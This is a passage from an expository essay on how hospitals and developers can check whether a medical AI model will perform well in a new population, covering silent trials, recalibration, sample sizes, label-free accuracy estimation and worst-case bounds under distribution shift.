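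Youssef and colleagues suggest testing the model on the hospital's past records and then running it in silent mode, where it scores real patients as they arrive but nobody treating them sees the scores. British researchers ran a chest X-ray program this way and used the results to choose its settings, as described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Silent mode protects patients from untested advice and keeps the model from influencing the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues could not rule out such influence, because their alerts were live and an alert may lead a doctor to order the tests that later define a sepsis case.

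Silent running can't show how staff will respond to the scores, which is where Google's retinal algorithm ran into trouble in Thailand. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by Adelaide University researchers found huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and no clear guidelines for them.

Next, the hospital collects target labels for both flagged and unflagged patients, because any cases the model missed are among the unflagged. It can then check discrimination, meaning how well the scores rank patients, usually with AUC. If the ranking is poor, moving the threshold won't help much, and the hospital has to retrain the model or reject it.

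If the ranking is good but the predicted risks are wrong, recalibration may be enough. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to the local cases:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b · log-odds(old risk)

Changing a moves all the risks up or down. The earlier correction for a rarer illness is the special case where b is 1 and a comes from the change in prevalence. Changing b, called the calibration slope, spreads the risks out or pulls them closer together. For the COVID-19 model the average slope was 0.50, so its predictions were too extreme. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. As long as b is positive, the order of patients by risk stays the same, and so does the AUC. Fitting two numbers takes far fewer cases than retraining a model.

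The hospital then sets the threshold by choosing the score that catches the share of ill patients it wants and counting the resulting false alarms. It should confirm the result on other cases, since a threshold will look a little too good on the cases used to choose it. If no threshold catches enough ill patients with a tolerable number of false alarms, the hospital shouldn't release the product.

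All of this has to happen again when the vendor updates the model, when the hospital buys new equipment, and at regular intervals in between. But Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that funding for monitoring and recalibration is rare.

### What a test costs

The main expense is finding enough people who are ill. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity of medical tests*, give the standard formula for the number of people a study needs:

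n = z² · S · (1 − S) / (L² · π)

Here S is the expected sensitivity, L is the margin of error on either side, π is the prevalence, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the part of the formula without π is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 confirmed cases. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* gives 158 as the number required, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of 100 to 200. To find 139 cases, a hospital would have to test about 700 people where 20% are ill, and nearly 7,000 where 2% are.

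Halving the margin of error quadruples these numbers. Each group that needs a separate estimate, such as women over 60 or people with darker skin, also needs its own 139 cases. At the Seoul health-check clinic, where about 1 person in 1,900 had a weak heart, finding 139 cases would take more than 250,000 ECGs. That study had 32 cases, so its 90.6% sensitivity has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

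A hospital could verify fewer people, but it might then get a poor estimate of the model's sensitivity. Suppose it verified everyone the model flagged and only a sample of the rest. Among the 7,000 people above, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would miss 14 ill people and leave more than 6,000 people unflagged in total. A random sample of 500 unflagged people would contain about one of the 14, and an estimate of sensitivity based on one missed case is nearly worthless. The hospital could instead use known cases from its records, but patients whose illness doctors have already noticed are probably easier to detect than the ones screening is meant to find.

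Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity, because people without the disease are easy to find. Estimating a specificity of about 80% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 of them. The extra false alarms that the Korean heart program raised in Kenya would have shown up in a fairly small test. A clinic that lacks the resources to measure sensitivity can still learn whether a product will produce more false alarms than it can handle.

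Very small tests can do harm if people ignore how much the results vary by chance. With 20 local cases, a program whose true sensitivity is 90% will catch 16 or fewer about one time in eight, and a hospital might reject it. A program whose true sensitivity is only 75% will catch 18 or more about one time in eleven, and the hospital might buy it. This is another reason to read local results alongside those from other sites.

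Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on a test from a similar population to avoid the expense of a local one. Nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, they say, and two hospitals with the same kinds of patients can have different equipment and routines. The objection is fair, though a rough judgement of similarity may be all a small clinic can afford.

### Three retinal programs in northern India

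In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) used a modest local test to look for a program that could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in Indian public clinics. They invited five companies. One declined, and another, whose program had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The researchers tested the remaining three programs on 250 people with diabetes in and around Chandigarh, using a low-cost camera.

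Sensitivity ranged from about 60% to 98%, and specificity from 14% to 96%. The program with the highest sensitivity achieved it by flagging 446 of the 500 eyes, while the human grader had found disease in 133. The researchers chose the program with the best overall accuracy, which had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 68%. The study compared yes-or-no answers, so it can't show whether a different threshold would have improved any of the programs.

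More than a quarter of the eyes had the disease, so 250 people provided 133 diseased eyes, close to the 139 in the calculation above. The real precision is somewhat lower because two eyes from one person tend to be alike. The sample was still easily large enough to rule out a program that flags nearly everyone.

The company then trained the chosen program for four more months, and the researchers tested it on 343 people at a health centre in the Moga district of Punjab. They report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, but these figures are probably swapped. The graders found disease in 189 eyes and the program flagged only 124, so it can't have caught more than about 66% of the diseased eyes. A sensitivity of about 65% and a specificity of 99.6% would fit those counts. If so, the retrained program still missed about a third of diseased eyes, though it caught 79% of the cases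 serious enough to refer. A health official who read only the reported figures would think it missed almost nobody.

### Separate models for separate countries

Some researchers go further and build a new model for each place. *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* (2026) describes separate models for Sweden, Chile and Singapore. They use information available in the first 14 weeks of pregnancy to predict whether the mother or baby will come to serious harm. The Swedish data covered 727,354 pregnancies, the Singaporean data 37,813 and the Chilean data 5,934. The AUCs were 0.65 in Sweden and Chile and 0.60 in Singapore. These scores are low, but the existing ways of picking out high-risk pregnancies scored only 0.52 to 0.56.

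The researchers conclude that countries need their own models. Bad outcomes, as the study defined them, occurred in 10% of Swedish pregnancies, 16% of Singaporean ones and 22% of Chilean ones. One component of that definition, a newborn's admission to intensive care for ventilation or brain injury from lack of oxygen, was about 60 times as common in the Singapore data as in the Swedish data. A difference that large probably reflects how hospitals admit and record patients more than how healthy the babies were, so the outcome also partly measured hospital practice.

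But the study never ran one country's model unchanged in another, so it doesn't show that a single model would have done worse. A model that began with Swedish data reached 0.65 in Chile and 0.60 in Singapore, the same as the models built separately there. Local training didn't guarantee good calibration either. The Chilean model had a calibration slope of about 1.45 on patients from the hospital that supplied its training data, so its predictions were not extreme enough. A hospital with a few thousand records may do better to adapt a model from elsewhere and test it locally than to build one from scratch.

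### Places without the means to test

If regulators required a local test everywhere, places that couldn't run one would have to do without the product or trust somebody else's result. Many of these places have few specialists, so they could benefit most from a screening program.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed such tests and who controlled the resources they needed, such as computers, money and access to the model. It covers 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings, mostly language models but also medical tools, and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes.

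African researchers designed the test in eight of the 12 projects. They also fully controlled the resources in two of those eight, and only those two reached what the study rates as high independence. The other six reached partial independence at most. Twelve cases are too few to show more than a pattern, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern partly follows from their definitions, since they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

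In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no public record of it running any models. Low income can't fully explain this, because Canada has no documented model runs either. The lead institutes ran the models, and their automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Computing power is not always what is missing, either. In one of the 12 projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who ran the whole study on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals could have afforded the card, but according to Adan and colleagues, they lacked a combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

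The demand for *recurring* tests is the hardest to meet. All 12 projects depended on grants, free computing credits or other resources that run out. Adan and colleagues recommend funding that lasts several years, direct access to the models, and the right to publish what the tests find. For a medical product, a clinic would also need people to verify the answers, and at a prevalence of 2%, each good estimate of sensitivity would again require nearly 7,000 patients.

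## The view that performance can be predicted before any local labels exist

A clinic that can't afford to verify thousands of answers may still have thousands of ECGs or X-rays on file. On the third view, developers can predict how well a product will perform there by combining these unlabelled inputs with labelled test results from the source population and an assumption about how the two populations differ.

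### Reweighting the test results

Suppose a developer tested a product on 1,000 source users, 80% of them younger and 20% older. It was wrong for 5% of the younger users and 20% of the older ones, so its overall error rate was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In the target population, 30% of users are younger and 70% are older. If the error rate within each age group stays the same, the overall rate there will be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%.

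Importance weighting does the same calculation for any kind of input. Each source case x gets a weight, called the density ratio, which measures how much more common that input is in the target than in the source:

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

Here the weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a younger user and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for an older one. The developer then computes

target error = average over source cases of w(x) · error(x)

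where error(x) is 1 if the product got that case wrong and 0 if it got it right.

The formula works because the target error is the error rate for each kind of input, averaged according to how often that input occurs in the target population. Multiplying the source frequencies by w(x) gives those target frequencies. The formula requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, because otherwise the ratio w(x) would divide by zero. It also requires covariate shift, under which the error rate for a given input is the same in both populations.

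Age has only two values in this example, but an ECG consists of thousands of measurements, and nobody knows how common each possible recording is. Developers therefore usually train a second model to predict whether an input came from the source or the target. If it is trained on equal numbers from each, its odds for "target" estimate the density ratio. In the age example, 100 users from each population would include 70 older users from the target and 20 from the source, so the odds that an older user comes from the target are 70 to 20, or 3.5.

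Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. A standard approximation for how many ordinary cases the weighted ones are worth is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the 1,000 users above, this gives 1,000² / 2,562.5, or about 390. The 200 older users now account for 70% of the total weight, so chance differences among them affect the estimate much more. The margin of error on the 15.5% is about 4 points either way, compared with about 2 if the developer had 1,000 labelled cases from the target. If only 10 of the 1,000 source users had been older, the test would be only about as precise as one with 20 labelled cases from the target.

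A larger source sample would fix the imprecision but would not help if the covariate shift assumption were false. Suppose the product's error rate for older users in the target is actually 30%, perhaps because they have other illnesses that its inputs don't record. The true overall rate is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%. Importance weighting still gives 15.5%, because it takes the error rate for older users from the source. The target's ages are exactly what the developer expected, so no check on the inputs would raise a warning.

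A developer who assumes label shift instead can weight each case by P_target(y) / P_source(y), where y is the case's right answer. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, note that under this assumption unlabelled inputs are enough to work out how common each answer is in the target. Suppose the earlier test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 11.6% of people in a new place. If a share π of the people there are ill, the test should flag 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of them. Setting this equal to 11.6% gives π = 2%.

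The same calculation would have been badly wrong for the Korean heart program. Using the Seoul clinic's sensitivity and false alarm rate, it would have estimated that about 34% of the scanned Kenyan patients had a weak ventricle, but the scans found 14%. A hospital that trusted this estimate would have expected fewer than a quarter of the errors the program made.

### Outcomes recorded for only some people

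These formulas take for granted that every source case has a known answer. But a bank learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, and a hospital knows a patient's troponin level (a blood marker of heart damage) only if a doctor ordered the test. This is the *selective labels* problem, and Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with it and covariate shift together. They multiply two weights:

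target error = average over source cases of w(x) · [D / π(x)] · error(x)

D is 1 if the hospital recorded the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and π(x) is now the probability that the hospital records the outcome for a patient like x. If the hospital records one outcome in ten for some group, each recorded patient in that group stands in for ten.

In the example above, suppose the source had recorded outcomes for half of the 800 younger users (400) but only a tenth of the 200 older ones (20). The error rate among these 420 cases is 5.7%, which is below even the source's own error rate. The double weighting recovers the correct 15.5% for the target, but each older case has a weight of 35, and the effective sample size is only about 40.

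Ulichney and Coston make the estimate more stable by adding a model that predicts the product's error for each kind of patient. They average the model's predictions over the target's inputs and use the weighted source cases to correct that average. The remaining bias depends on the errors in the model multiplied by the errors in the weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

They tested this on records from American intensive care units, training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes, so that they knew the true error, their method was the least biased at all three. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be very inaccurate. They then used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the tests. For a blood marker of heart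 strain, the uncorrected error measured at the training hospital was well below their estimate of the error at two of the three hospitals. The true error there is unknown because the missing tests were never done, so the real data show that the choice of method matters but can't establish which method is right.

Two of the assumptions can't be checked directly with the data. One is covariate shift, and the other is that the recorded inputs explain who got tested, apart from chance. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks grey and short of breath breaks the second assumption if nobody records those signs. When Ulichney and Coston broke either assumption in simulations, every method they tried became more biased as the violation grew.

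### Drawing what differs

If a prediction depends entirely on an assumption, that assumption should be explicit. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who work on cause and effect, developed a way to state such assumptions. In *External Validity* (2014), they ask when an experimental result from one population is *transportable* to another in which nobody can run the experiment. They complain that researchers usually list threats to such a conclusion and rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. One reason they give is that a clearly stated assumption attracts more criticism.

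Their tool, the selection diagram, shows the relevant variables with arrows from causes to effects and marks each variable whose causes work differently in the two populations. The marks stand for unobserved factors that produce the differences, as *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) explains. A set of algebraic rules, the do-calculus, then determines whether the source result can be combined with observations from the target and, if so, which quantities need to be measured again.

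*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three short examples, which are easier to follow when set in a hospital. Suppose a trial at one hospital found that showing doctors a program's alerts prevented 1 death per 100 younger patients and 4 per 100 older ones.

In the first example, the populations differ only in age, so the mark is on age. Writing X for the alerts, Y for death, Z for age and an asterisk for the target, the effect there is

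P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

where do(x) means that someone sets X, as in an experiment, instead of merely observing it. The trial supplies the first term, and the new hospital only has to count its patients by age. If the trial hospital's patients were 80% younger and the new hospital's are 30% younger, the alerts prevented 1.6 deaths per 100 patients in the trial and should prevent 3.1 at the new hospital.

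In the second example, the two populations have the same ages, but Z is a trait that depends on age differently in each. Say Z is whether patients book appointments online, and older people near the new hospital rarely do. A developer who reweighted the trial by online booking would overestimate the age of the new hospital's patients. The correct approach is to use the trial result unchanged, even though the two populations differ on Z.

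In the third example, Z is something that X affects, such as how quickly staff give antibiotics after an alert. If staff respond differently at the new hospital, the formula requires P*(z | x), their speed of treatment with and without alerts. If that hospital has never had the alerts, the diagram shows that the formula depends on data that won't exist until someone tries the product there.

The method also covers simple prediction. If only the mix of ages differs, the developer has to count ages in the new population and use importance weighting to adjust the original test results to match. If the right answers for given inputs differ, the mark is on the answer itself, and somebody has to collect labels from the new population. The rules are complete for causal effects, meaning that if they produce no formula, none exists without further assumptions.

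But Pearl and Bareinboim say that non-experimental data can't supply the causal assumptions in the diagram, so leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that someone has to defend. The diagram is still better than a general assurance that two populations are similar, because a nurse who knows the new hospital can look at it and point out a missing mark.

### Reading accuracy from the model's own outputs

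Researchers have mostly tried to estimate the accuracy of image and text classifiers from how the models behave on the new inputs, because those inputs don't come with a short list of variables to put in a diagram.

The simplest method is to average the model's confidence on unlabeled data from the target population. If the average confidence is 90%, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This works only if the model is well calibrated on that population, and models calibrated on source data usually aren't.

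Garg and colleagues proposed a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Suppose the model's error rate is 8% in the source population. The developer finds the confidence level that 8% of source cases fall below, say 0.62. If 15% of target cases fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate in the target population is 15%. The confidence scores no longer have to be true probabilities, but the same cut-off has to work in both populations. In their experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

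Another method is to train a second copy of the model from a different random start and count how often the two disagree on inputs from the target population. But two copies trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that agreement can even rise when the predictions are consistently wrong.

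The paper's own method, FRAP, combines the product's predictions with those of an outside model, CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and uses the result in place of the missing labels. The paper compares FRAP with older methods on 18 sets of images with known labels.

| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between copies | 14.9 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 |
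| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| COTT, the best earlier method | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

COTT compares the whole pattern of the model's predictions in the target with the pattern of labels in the source. Importance weighting did worst on four datasets with natural changes, with errors of 21 to 24 points. These changes can include kinds of object missing from the training data, and one would expect importance weighting to do badly without overlap between the source and the target.

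An average error of 6.5 points is too large for many decisions. If the method estimates 90% accuracy, the true accuracy could easily be 83%. No method was the most accurate on every dataset. ATC was the most accurate on satellite images, with an error of 2.3 points, but on altered images of handwritten digits it was off by 10 to 14 points, while plain average confidence was off by only 2. A developer without labels can't tell which of these cases a new population resembles. The outside model also seems to add only a little accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced it with random predictions, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's.

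Some researchers would accept a less precise estimate if it were rarely too optimistic. A method called Dis², from 2023, trains a *critic*, a second model that agrees with the product as much as possible on source inputs and disagrees with it as much as possible on target inputs. The critic represents the worst set of right answers that would still fit the source. The method then states that

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement in target − disagreement in source) + a margin for sample size

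This holds if the true answers are no less favourable to the product than the critic's.

Where the two populations overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the product on the same kinds of input, which makes the bound more pessimistic than it needs to be. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) fixes this by training the critic to disagree mainly on target inputs unlike any in the source. It uses a second model to tell the populations apart, as in importance weighting. The paper compares the methods on a range of image collections and one set of online comments.

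| Method | Average error (points) | Estimates that were not too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to release a product. ATC came closest on average, but it overstated accuracy about seven times in ten. ODD overstated it far less often, but its estimates were typically 12 points off. Mishra and Liu had set ODD's margin so that the bound should hold 99% of the time, but it held less often than that.

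ODD did worse with models trained to ignore the differences between source and target, a common technique for making a model more robust. The share of safe estimates fell to 73%, and when the method overestimated performance, it did so by about 7 points on average. Such training can erase information the product needs in the new population. It also makes the two populations look more alike than they are, so the critic provides too weak a test.

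For some buyers a yes-or-no answer is enough. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test whether a model's accuracy on a user's data is lower than in the original test by more than an agreed margin. Their filter uses the model's confidence and similar signals to estimate the chance that each prediction is correct, then compares the averages for the two sets of data. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". In almost 29,000 trials on satellite images, with the margin set at zero, the filter never rated a model suitable when accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points, but it sometimes did when the drop was smaller.

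That is a good result, but satellite images are a favourable kind of data, since ATC also did best on them. The filter's guarantee against false approvals depends on knowing how far off its estimates are in the target population. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider periodically collect a small labelled sample from a user. If the filter overstates accuracy by 4 points for the user and by 1 point in the original test, the provider would reduce the allowed drop by 3 points. The method then needs local labels, though it may need fewer than a full local test.

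All of these methods assume that the same input has the same right answer in both populations. This is mostly true of the collections used to test them, since a picture of a dog shows a dog in every country. The published error figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods work for products where the right answer might change, such as a program that predicts who will return to hospital.

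### Why unlabelled data can't reveal concept shift

A better method could improve on these figures, but any method would still need an assumption. The older users from the first example are enough for a short proof.

1. Imagine two target populations, A and B. In both, 30% of users are younger and 70% older, and every other input is equally common in both.
2. In A, the right answers are related to the inputs as they are in the source, so the product is wrong for 20% of older users. In B, some of the right answers for older users are different, and the product is wrong for 30% of them.
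3. A developer with unlabelled data sees only inputs. A sample from A looks just like a sample from B, and a million more users would not help, because the inputs have the same distribution.
4. Any method that uses the product, the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs therefore has the same information in both cases, and gives the same estimate.
5. The true error rate is 15.5% in A and 22.5% in B, so a single estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. The best compromise, 19%, is off by 3.5 points in both.

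Nothing in the argument limits how far the right answers can change between populations. With yes-or-no answers, there could be a population C where every right answer is the opposite of what it is in A, and the product would be wrong 84.5% of the time on the same inputs. Without an assumption about how much the answers change, the target error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, for a method meant to work with any classifier, the source data and the target inputs determine accuracy in the target only if they also determine P(Y|X) there. Anyone who knew P(Y|X) could build the best possible model for the target, so predicting a product's accuracy there is, in this sense, as hard as finding that model.

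They also show that a method that is correct under one assumption can be wrong under another, even with the same data. In a simple case, the test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and 20% of people in the source are ill. The test flags 11.6% of people in the target, and the developer knows nothing else about them.

| | If the change is label shift | If the change is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
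| People who are ill | 2% | 10% |
| Error rate | 10% | 6% |
| Flagged people who are ill | 16% | 69% |

Under label shift, the test still catches 90% of ill people, but far fewer people are ill. Under covariate shift, a flagged person is as likely to be ill as in the source population, but fewer people are flagged. Both explanations fit the data exactly. A clinic would probably reject the test under label shift and might welcome it under covariate shift.

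Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, extend the argument to products that list several possible answers when they are unsure, such as three possible skin conditions. They want the list to include the true condition at least, say, 90% of the time for *every* condition, including rare ones. Again, two targets can have identical inputs while a condition appears among certain patients in only one of them. A product that meets this requirement in both targets has to list that condition for those patients, so its lists are longer than necessary in the target where those patients don't have it. A product could always meet the requirement by listing every condition for every patient, but those lists would be useless.

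Their result doesn't rule out guarantees under stronger assumptions. If covariate shift holds and there is enough overlap, the source supplies the missing P(Y|X). If label shift holds, the source shows what cases of each condition look like. A developer can also assume a limit on how much more common any combination of input and answer is in the target than in the source. The guarantee then has to hold for the worst target population that limit allows.

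Without such an assumption, the developer needs target labels, and Han and colleagues calculate roughly how many. If a product has K possible answers and the threshold for each must be accurate to within a tolerance ε, the number of labels needed per answer grows in proportion to log K / ε². Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, as in the sample-size formula for sensitivity. Going from 10 answers to 100 about doubles the labels needed per answer, because all the thresholds have to be right at once, and multiplies the total by about 20.

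They also give the minimum number of verified cases their procedure needs to set useful thresholds. For ten conditions, with a 90% target for each and 95% confidence overall, the minimum is 57 cases of each condition. If one of the ten affects 1% of patients, finding 57 cases means examining about 5,700 people. These figures are for lists of answers, not for estimating accuracy, but they show that better statistics don't remove every label requirement.

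### Averages instead of records

A developer without local labels can still use a good deal of published information. For the test that flags 11.6% of people, suppose a health ministry has published a figure for how common the illness is. A figure close to 2% would rule out the covariate-shift explanation, and one close to 10% would rule out the label-shift explanation. A figure close to neither would mean that both assumptions had failed. A matching figure wouldn't prove an assumption true, since changes in different groups can cancel out.

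*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) uses such figures to improve a model. It assumes a developer has individual records from the source but only group sizes and averages from the target, for example the average age and average outcome in each ethnic group. Average outcomes carry some information about the right answers, so the method is not label-free, and the proof above doesn't rule out that it can detect some concept shift.

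Their method, SAGE, starts with a model trained on the source. It estimates from the differences between the two sets of averages how the model's parameters should change, and then makes a single adjustment in that direction. The size of the adjustment, γ, is between 0 and 1:

γ = (1/n_source + δ²) / (1/n_source + δ² + 1/n_target)

The n's are the numbers of people behind the source data and the target averages, and δ² measures how much the populations differ beyond what chance would explain. The model should move only a little toward the target averages if they come from few people, because they may be wrong by chance, and further if the populations differ a lot, because the source data then predict the target population poorly.

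Zhang and Rothenhäusler tried this on an American health survey, using training data from 1,000 people in one year to predict blood lead levels at least ten years earlier or later. The mean squared error fell from 0.107 to 0.074 with averages from 800 people in the target year, and to 0.085 with averages from only ten. With ten people, a version that assumed no difference between the years (δ² = 0) hardly improved on the original model, because the formula then gives an adjustment of only about 1%.

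The theory behind SAGE assumes that the populations differ in many small random ways and not in one systematic way. This assumption allows both the inputs and the right answers to change. The assumption didn't fully fit the lead data, where some pairs of years differed more systematically, but the method still helped there.

SAGE adapts a model but doesn't measure how well the adapted version works. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on Medicare payments to California hospitals and adapted it to seven Midwestern states, using averages from 80 records in each. The error fell by 26–39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but stayed about the same in Missouri and Indiana. The researchers could tell where the error had fallen because they tested the model on 1,000 individual records from each state that included the actual payments.

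## The view that release needs a guarantee for the worst case

A prediction from unlabelled data depends on an assumption about how the target population differs from the source, and if that assumption is wrong, the developer may release a product that fails. Supporters of the fourth view would consider every target population that seems plausible instead of relying on one assumption. They would work out how badly the product could do in the worst case and release it only if they could accept that result.

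The set of plausible populations needs a limit. If the right answers can change freely between populations, the error could be as high as 100%, and no product would pass. Too wide a limit will block useful products, while too narrow a limit may exclude the population that actually uses the product. Most of the technical work on this view is about where to draw the limit.

### The Ben-David bound

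The classic guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The developer can measure the source error with an ordinary test.

The second term, ½d, measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two models of the same type as h will disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. Populations can look different and still be close on this measure, as long as the difference doesn't much change how often any two models of this type disagree.

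The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one model of this type can achieve. It is small if a single model could do well on both the source and the target.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

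A developer can estimate d without labels by training a second model to tell source inputs from target inputs. If this model is wrong on a share e of a balanced sample, the estimate of ½d is 1 − 2e. This is 0 if the model can only guess, 0.2 if it is right 60% of the time, and 0.9 if it is right 95% of the time. In the last case, the guarantee for a product with a source error of 5% is useless, because it only limits the target error to 95% plus λ.

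The distance also depends on the type of model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates this with two populations that a straight-line classifier can't separate but a more flexible one separates fairly well. Flexible models therefore tend to have larger distances and weaker guarantees, even if the difference they detect has nothing to do with the task. Finding the model that best separates the populations is also computationally intractable for most types of model, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who uses a weaker one will underestimate the distance, so the result is no longer a strict upper limit.

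Estimating d from a finite sample adds a margin of

4 · √[(2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. For a straight-line rule on nine measurements, v is 10. With 10,000 inputs from each population and 95% confidence, the margin alone is 57 percentage points, and with a million inputs it is still 7. The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for deciding whether to release a particular product.

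The two definitions of a weak heart described earlier have cutoffs of 40% and 35%. If 3% of people in both places fall between the cutoffs, every program will be wrong about each of them under one definition or the other, so λ is at least 3 points. Estimating λ generally requires target labels, because part of it is an error rate in the target. A developer with enough target labels to estimate λ could measure the product's error directly and wouldn't need the bound.

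*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that λ is still needed under covariate shift, where the right answers stay the same. A method without target labels can fail unless the inputs are similar *and* some model of the chosen type does well in both populations. The paper also describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the source data greatly improves the model in one and badly damages it in the other.

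Training a model to ignore the differences between the two populations shrinks the distance between them, but doesn't solve the problem either. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a counterexample in which the populations are made to look alike and the source error is low, but the model still fails in the target. Something similar could happen if tumours looked bright on one hospital's scans and dark on another's. Training could match the tumours from the first hospital with the healthy tissue from the second. The model would then get every target case wrong, even though both measurable terms of the bound were zero.

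### Sharper versions

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, the 2025 paper that compares pairs of points from the two populations, turns this comparison into a new bound. It measures the shift in inputs by optimal transport, which is roughly the least total distance that the source inputs would have to move to become the target inputs. It then adds the average difference in right answers between the paired points:

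target error ≤ source error + A · (shift in inputs) + B · (shift in answers)

A depends on how sharply the model's output and the resulting error can change when the input changes slightly. B depends on how sharply the error can change when the right answer does. The paper tests the bound on a model that predicts how well enzymes withstand heat, trained on one family of enzymes and applied to 179 other families. The estimated bound followed the actual error closely and was usually slightly above it.

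That is far tighter than the older bound would usually be. But the paper uses labelled target cases to estimate the shift in answers, so its method can't replace local labels before release, though it can help explain why a product failed in a new place.

In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026), Stavropoulos removed a different source of slack. When a developer trains the best available model on source data, the bound is the sum of that model's source error, a distance and λ. Stavropoulos showed that with another training objective, the source error drops out of this sum. Suppose the best model of some type is wrong 5% of the time, and the source and target are identical. The older bound is 15%, because λ counts the 5% twice and the source error adds it again. The new bound is 10%, apart from a small allowance for estimation.

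Suppose that, for every model f of a given type, the product h disagrees with f on target inputs no more often than f is wrong in the source. Then this also holds for the best joint model. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with that model plus that model's own target error, which together are at most λ. A developer can check the condition with labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Stavropoulos also studies learning algorithms that may refuse to return a model they can't certify, which is a sensible option for a release decision. But the guarantee still depends on λ, which is unknown.

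### The worst group of a given size

Another way to limit the plausible targets is to consider only groups within the source population. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, ask how badly a finished model could do on any group that makes up at least a share α of the source. The developer chooses the attributes that define groups, written Z, such as age, sex and income, but does not have to list the groups in advance. A population Q counts if the source P is a mixture

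P = a · Q + (1 − a) · Q′, with a ≥ α

where Q′ is everyone else. Let μ(Z) be the model's average error for people with attributes Z. The worst-case error W(α) is the highest average of μ(Z) over any such Q. To find it, one sorts people from the highest μ(Z) to the lowest and averages over the first fraction α:

W(α) = average of μ(Z) over the worst fraction α of the source

Investors use the same formula, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to measure the average loss in their worst cases.

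Suppose the source consists of five equally large groups, with error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%.

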